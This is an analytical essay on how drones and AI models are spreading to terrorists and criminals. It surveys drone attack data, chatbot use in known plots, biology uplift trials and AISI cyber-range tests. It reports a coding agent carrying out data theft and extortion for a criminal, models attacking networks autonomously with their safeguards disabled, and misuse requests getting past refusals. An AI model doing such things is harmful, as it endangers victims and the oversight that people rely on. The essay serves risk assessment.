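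Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data. In a 2025 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage write that Iranian officials have openly acknowledged sharing drone technology with Hezbollah, and that Hamas also benefited from its ties to Iran. That share is only a rough guide to where the drones came from, because a group with a powerful patron can also buy drones commercially. Hamas, for example, used small commercial drones to knock out observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border when it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

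In January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a remote American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 other people. Haugstvedt notes that an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq claimed responsibility. The Lowy Institute names the militia as Kataib Hezbollah and calls the three soldiers the first American deaths attributed to enemy drones. The attack would support Cronin's theory only if the militia had bought or built the drone itself, and Iran's backing makes it more likely that a state supplied it. The attack is therefore weak evidence that small groups can now reach a superpower's troops with technology from a shop.

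Much of the evidence that non-state groups have gained "reach" comes from the Houthis. In Haugstvedt's data, they are responsible for every drone attack on commercial shipping, 88.2% of those on civilian airports and most of those on energy infrastructure. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage treat the Houthis' long-range drones as the notable exception in a period when most groups copied the Islamic State. Without the Houthis, who are linked to Iran, the record up to 2023 consists mostly of short-range attacks on soldiers and rival fighters.

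State involvement can go well beyond supply. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards set up covert Iraqi cells to attack Gulf neighbors* (2026) describes three or four cells of about ten fighters each, which launched at least seven drone attacks on Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in April and May 2026. These small groups could strike at long range, but a government created them and chose their enemies.

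A spokesman for Mali's FLA told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained the group in 2023, in a 30-day course outside the country. The reporters could not establish who the Ukrainians were, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. The drones were apparently commercial models that smugglers brought into the desert. If this is right, the group got most of its drones from the market and much of its skill from foreigners at war with Russia.

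JNIM is a useful comparison, although nobody knows whether its allies passed on some of that training. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied 245 drone incidents in West and Central Africa up to July 2026. They found that JNIM carried out the most strikes but had shown no new capability for over a year, while the FLA attacked less often, learned faster and hit more precisely. Cheap consumer products seem to be enough for many simple attacks, but expert help probably matters more for their quality.

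### The argument that drone warfare would spread slowly

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that people greatly exaggerated the spread of drone warfare. They said that making advanced weapons takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them takes organisation and infrastructure. They examined surveillance drones, combat drones and loitering munitions, which wait over an area before diving at a target. Even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them.

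The Gillis were writing mainly about states, but in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), an article for The Diplomat, they addressed the argument that terrorists do not need sophisticated aircraft. They answered that mortars and car bombs were "just much more cost effective". They also expected that drone use by poor countries or non-state actors would not promote regional instability.

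Later events have weakened the Gillis' argument about cost. The Islamic State's drone campaign began within months of it, and by 2026 Sahelian insurgents were threatening airfields and fuel depots with drones that cost a few hundred dollars. In April 2026 the FLA and JNIM seized parts of the Malian city of Kidal in an assault that included drone strikes on the control station for the army's far more expensive drones. The Gillis may still be right if the measure is deaths per attack, since the average for drones is so low. But drones can also follow a patrol from the air and film their own attacks, which car bombs cannot do.

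The Gillis' argument about organisation has held up much better. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that each new capability takes months or years of preparation, and requires trained pilots, specialist support and enough spare drones to lose some while practising. The FLA has a dedicated drone unit, and the Islamic State had its bureaucracy. But the Gillis missed that an insurgent group can build such an organisation, at least for small drones.

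The barriers have also fallen since 2016. Armed first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, became common in Ukraine in 2023, and JNIM was using them by February 2025. This partly supports Cronin's rule that terrorists adopt technology in its later waves, though the delay was only about two years. Sahelian groups have also become faster at copying one another, in some cases taking as little as two months.

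As for instability, the FLA and JNIM have clearly gained from drones, but Lyammouri and Milnes trace the war itself to bad government and local grievances. The insurgents also face very weak defences, as counter-drone systems engaged their drones in only ten of the 245 incidents. *The drone revolution?*, an academic article on the later debate, describes a consensus that drones help non-state fighters disrupt and destroy but do not decide who wins. It nevertheless considers the Houthis an early case of rebels who successfully coerced a foreign state.

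### Who chooses the target

Cronin's boldest forecasts concern machines that choose their own targets. These are easily confused with less automated drones. Under remote control, a pilot steers the drone. With automatic navigation, software flies it to a place, or keeps it on an object, that a person has chosen. Targeting is autonomous only when the software itself decides what or whom to hit.

A first-person-view drone is normally under remote control, but some footage from Mali may show automation as well. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle and dives, and Lyammouri and Milnes report that FLA operators adjust the lock after a first hit. If software held the lock, this was only automatic navigation, because a person had picked the vehicle.

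The closest the Sahel has come to Cronin's "Autonomous Swarms" was on 11 March 2026, when the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm but add that it meets neither the US Department of Homeland Security's definition nor NATO's, which both require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate in flight. Twenty-five drones are a serious threat to an airfield, but humans directed these, so the attack does not confirm Cronin's forecast.

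In 2025, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage still treated AI-assisted targeting as something that could make future attacks more precise. In Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, Lyammouri said that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming. Those capabilities would help a drone reach its target, not select it.

A non-state group may nonetheless have used an autonomous weapon. Haugstvedt's statistics cover who attacked, where, with how many drones and to what effect, but not how a drone found its target. ACLED notes the type of drone only when its sources mention it. Either database could contain an autonomous strike that nobody recognised, since from the ground it would look much like a piloted one. Settling the question would take wreckage, captured software or a credible confession.

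The use of facial recognition is even harder to trace. If an assassin used it to identify someone in a crowd and then shot them with a pistol, a drone database would omit the killing. The drone record therefore neither supports nor refutes Cronin's claim about assassination. The evidence would have to come from the police files and trials for individual killings.

### Drones beside guns, bombs, knives and vehicles

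Even in wars, drones probably account for a small share of attacks. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events worldwide in 2025, or over 500 a day. Haugstvedt found about as many drone attacks in 18 years as ACLED recorded violent events in two days. Even if non-state groups carried out 5,000 drone attacks in 2025, a generous assumption that is more than thirty times ACLED's figure for Colombia, they would make up less than 3% of the year's violent events.

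The comparison is crude because government forces took part in 74% of the events, so drones' share of non-state attacks alone could be much higher. ACLED also files attacks that combine drones and guns as battles, which obscures the use of drones. Sometimes it is unclear which weapons were used. Serwat (2026) writes in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack* that after the Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport in January 2026, some reports described explosives from drones, while others described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades.

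In countries at peace, the share is likely to be much smaller. Non-state groups used drones in at least 17 countries in 2025. ACLED names four of them, Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria, which all have armed conflict or powerful cartels. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage describe the American plots before 2014 as limited and largely aspirational. Experts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) consider the gap between the drone threat and the response significant, but their judgement concerns risk rather than the number of attacks.

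Yet consumer drones are at least as easy to buy in Paris or Chicago as in northern Mali, so the difference probably lies in the buyer's circumstances. The Islamic State could experiment in deserts and cities that it largely controlled, and JNIM can train, lose drones and try again. A lone attacker in a peaceful city has nowhere to practise with explosives and usually already has a knife or a car. Cronin's ten features describe the technology, but whether people use it as a weapon also depends on whether they have territory, time and comrades.

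## Evidence on AI models: known cases and controlled tests

Witnesses can see a drone and investigators can examine its wreckage, but a chatbot's part in an attack usually comes to light only when police search the attacker's devices or an AI company checks its own records. The known cases therefore over-represent people who died or were caught with their chat history intact. Controlled tests avoid this bias, but their conditions are artificial.

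### Attacks and plots

On 1 January 2025, a supporter of the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Broekaert and Clarke use Cronin's theory to explain his choice of equipment. He scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses, rented the truck through a peer-to-peer service and chose an electric model, perhaps because it makes less noise. The case fits Cronin's list well, since these were ordinary consumer products and the glasses let him film without holding up a phone. But it is weak evidence about AI, because he killed with the truck and, according to the FBI, used the glasses to record video, which requires only a camera.

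Later that day a US soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The vehicle exploded and injured seven people. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks laws. OpenAI replied that its model had given him information already available online, along with warnings. A search engine would very probably have been as useful to him, and he had Special Forces training.

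In May 2025 Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to the federal complaint against his alleged accomplice, Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. This may have saved him some effort, since a chatbot can answer follow-up questions about a person's specific plan. But a chatbot could not supply the chemicals for the bomb, which prosecutors said the accomplice had shipped to him.

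A bombing in Delhi in November 2025 killed more than ten people. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian discuss the case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Indian investigators reportedly wrote in their charge sheet that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. He evidently did not rely on AI alone, and the attack used a car bomb rather than a rocket.

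Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025 for planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, and no imminent plot. The logs gave police a written record of his intentions, but it is unclear whether he got past the model's safeguards or learned anything.

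There is no good evidence that any of these attacks would have failed, or killed fewer people, without AI. Byman and Subrahmanian say that much of the information AI offers attackers is already online, and that AI mainly changes how fast it can be organised for a particular user. Broekaert and Clarke warn that the small number of known cases reflects how little outsiders can see, because many foiled plots never become public. That is a good reason not to treat the known cases as the total, but it does not show how many hidden cases there are or whether AI mattered more in them.

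Islamic State supporters have used AI more for propaganda than for anything else. Broekaert and Clarke trace this use to about 2023. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared using AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but it soon retracted the declaration. Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence so far that AI propaganda has brought larger audiences or more recruits, so Cronin's 2023 warning about disinformation has come true more clearly in the propaganda produced than in its effects.

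### Crimes committed on computers

Cronin's warning about malicious software has better support. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a criminal who used the coding agent made by the company, which develops the Claude models, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for ways into networks, helped decide which data to take and drafted ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. A search engine could only have found instructions for some of this.

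The same report describes a person who sold ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired its main parts without Claude. A working tool from someone who lacked the skill to make it is close to the strongest evidence one could ask for. Outsiders cannot check the chat records behind this judgement, but a company is unlikely to invent such a story about its own product.

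Both criminals wanted money. Terrorists have had access to hacking tools for decades, yet according to the West Point article on generative AI, nobody can confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. This may mean that AI has made such attacks easier, but that most terrorists were not trying to carry them out.

### Trials of uplift in biology

No known attack bears on Cronin's warning about toxins, so the best evidence comes from trials of uplift, the improvement a model brings over other resources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices tried laboratory tasks that together represented the work of building a virus.

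Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even this could be due to chance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is stronger evidence against a huge effect on individual tasks than against a moderate one. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling in the completion rate.

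A second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had a very different result. Participants answered hard biology questions on a computer, sometimes over many hours, and did no lab work. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the most out of the models. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble obtaining sensitive information despite the safeguards.

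The most likely explanation for the difference is that a model can supply knowledge more easily than manual skill. This supports Byman and Subrahmanian's view that tacit knowledge, materials and laboratory equipment remain major obstacles to biological terrorism. The laboratory trial's organisers removed some of these obstacles by providing a workspace and supplies, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

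The trial also left out things that would help an attacker. The novices worked for one summer, while a determined group could spend years and recruit a trained biologist. The models dated from mid-2025, and the field moves quickly, so the result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, though it is good evidence about those of 2025. Byman and Subrahmanian note that advanced models increasingly outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which is the kind of help a struggling novice needs.

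### The test on a hardened network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The range was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for an attacker to find.

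AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 at $429. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

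Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security staff were watching it, so the test cannot show whether a model would escape detection. The models started without passwords, but a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. This put them roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold, and gaining one is a large part of many real attacks.

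Other conditions are harder to assess. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. The twelve successes out of twelve were all on this one network, and a company with different weaknesses could be easier or harder to break into.

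Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, used real software and hardware for part of its own evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. But the improvement from one model to the next is large at every level except the highest. GPT-6 Astra also failed most of the medium and hard challenges, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean it can break into every system.

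Neither evaluation measures uplift, because neither compares people with and without AI. This matters less for a crime that takes place entirely on computers than it does in biology. If a model can carry out the whole attack from a general instruction, the person giving the instruction needs little skill. Such a model lowers barriers much more directly than anything in the chatbot cases.

So far this ability has not produced a visible wave of attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This was still true in November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The cyber chief, Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security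 Centre (NCSC), expects the rise to come because attackers can now find old weaknesses on an enormous scale. It may not have come yet because defenders found many of those weaknesses first, because attackers have been slow to adopt the best models, or because the companies' safeguards have held most attackers back.

### What the experts disagree about

Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that already has a reliable method risks a lot by experimenting. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and better advice does little to fix these problems.

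The West Point article is more sceptical and questions whether generative AI is a step change in terrorist capability. It argues from history that terrorists adopt new communication technology early but mostly attack with whatever is cheap and available. It cites the warnings about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war, and later warnings about cyberterrorism, and argues that attention to imagined catastrophes takes money and time from more ordinary threats. The article also says that nobody has empirically tested Cronin's list of features.

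Weapons of mass destruction are a weak comparison, because access to them stayed restricted, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Cyberterrorism is a better precedent, because the tools were easy to get and terrorists still did little with them. But terrorists lacked skill as well as interest, and Zero Energy suggests that lack of skill is becoming much less of a constraint.

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (War on the Rocks, March 2026), Brian Fishman, who formerly led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, sees a bigger change. He argues that armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons that might hit the wrong target, whereas terrorists who attack civilians can tolerate many more mistakes, so free open-weight models that run on simple devices would be good enough for them. He expects attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons within the next few years. Fishman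 discloses that his company sells safety services to AI firms, which gives him a commercial interest in concern about misuse. He wrote most of the article in late 2024.

These positions partly overlap. Byman and Subrahmanian also expect AI to help less capable attackers, and Fishman agrees that catastrophic scenarios deserve scrutiny but worries mainly that simpler attacks get too little. They differ over how much a more competent amateur matters, which depends on what currently stops amateurs. If they lack information, chatbots should already have made a noticeable difference, and there is little sign of one in the known plots. If they lack the ability to carry out a long technical task, AI removes that obstacle on a computer but not yet in a laboratory. Fishman's autonomous drone falls in between, because software could choose the target but a person would still have to build and arm the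 aircraft.

### Whether advanced AI is an open technology

Cronin calls a technology open if the public can buy, use and alter it, and combine it with other things. The strongest commercial models meet only part of this definition. Customers can buy access and connect the model to other software, but the model stays on the company's servers and customers can alter it only as far as the company permits.

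Jennifer Spindel points out that the drone maker DJI, unlike Nobel, could follow its products after the sale. This applies even more strongly to AI, because an AI company can read its customers' requests and refuse them one by one. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into prohibited cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them more closely. According to Thesis9, OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists. The public therefore cannot use quite the same product that broke into Zero Energy so reliably.

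With a refusal rate of 91.5%, about one request in twelve got through, and a patient attacker can make many requests. Each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice, but the company must then act on what it notices. Broekaert and Clarke write that OpenAI had already flagged chats by the attacker in the 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but failed to act on them appropriately.

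Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, meet every part of Cronin's definition. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026. Most are presumably variants or of little use to a terrorist, but so many models would be hard to supervise. Broekaert and Clarke found an Islamic State supporter telling others that a model on their own computer would not report their questions to the authorities.

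AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models on cyber tasks. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it roughly matched.

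OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. The NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably have comparable cyber abilities by 2027, 陈 (2026) reported in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AISI was more cautious in the summer, when it said its measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jumps in closed ones since April.

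A single company can decide to publish a model's parameters, whereas it was governments that decided to spread the Kalashnikov. Firms that host the published model for customers still have some control over its use. Fishman wants these firms to watch for abuse. Such monitoring would hinder people who cannot afford the hardware to run a large model themselves.
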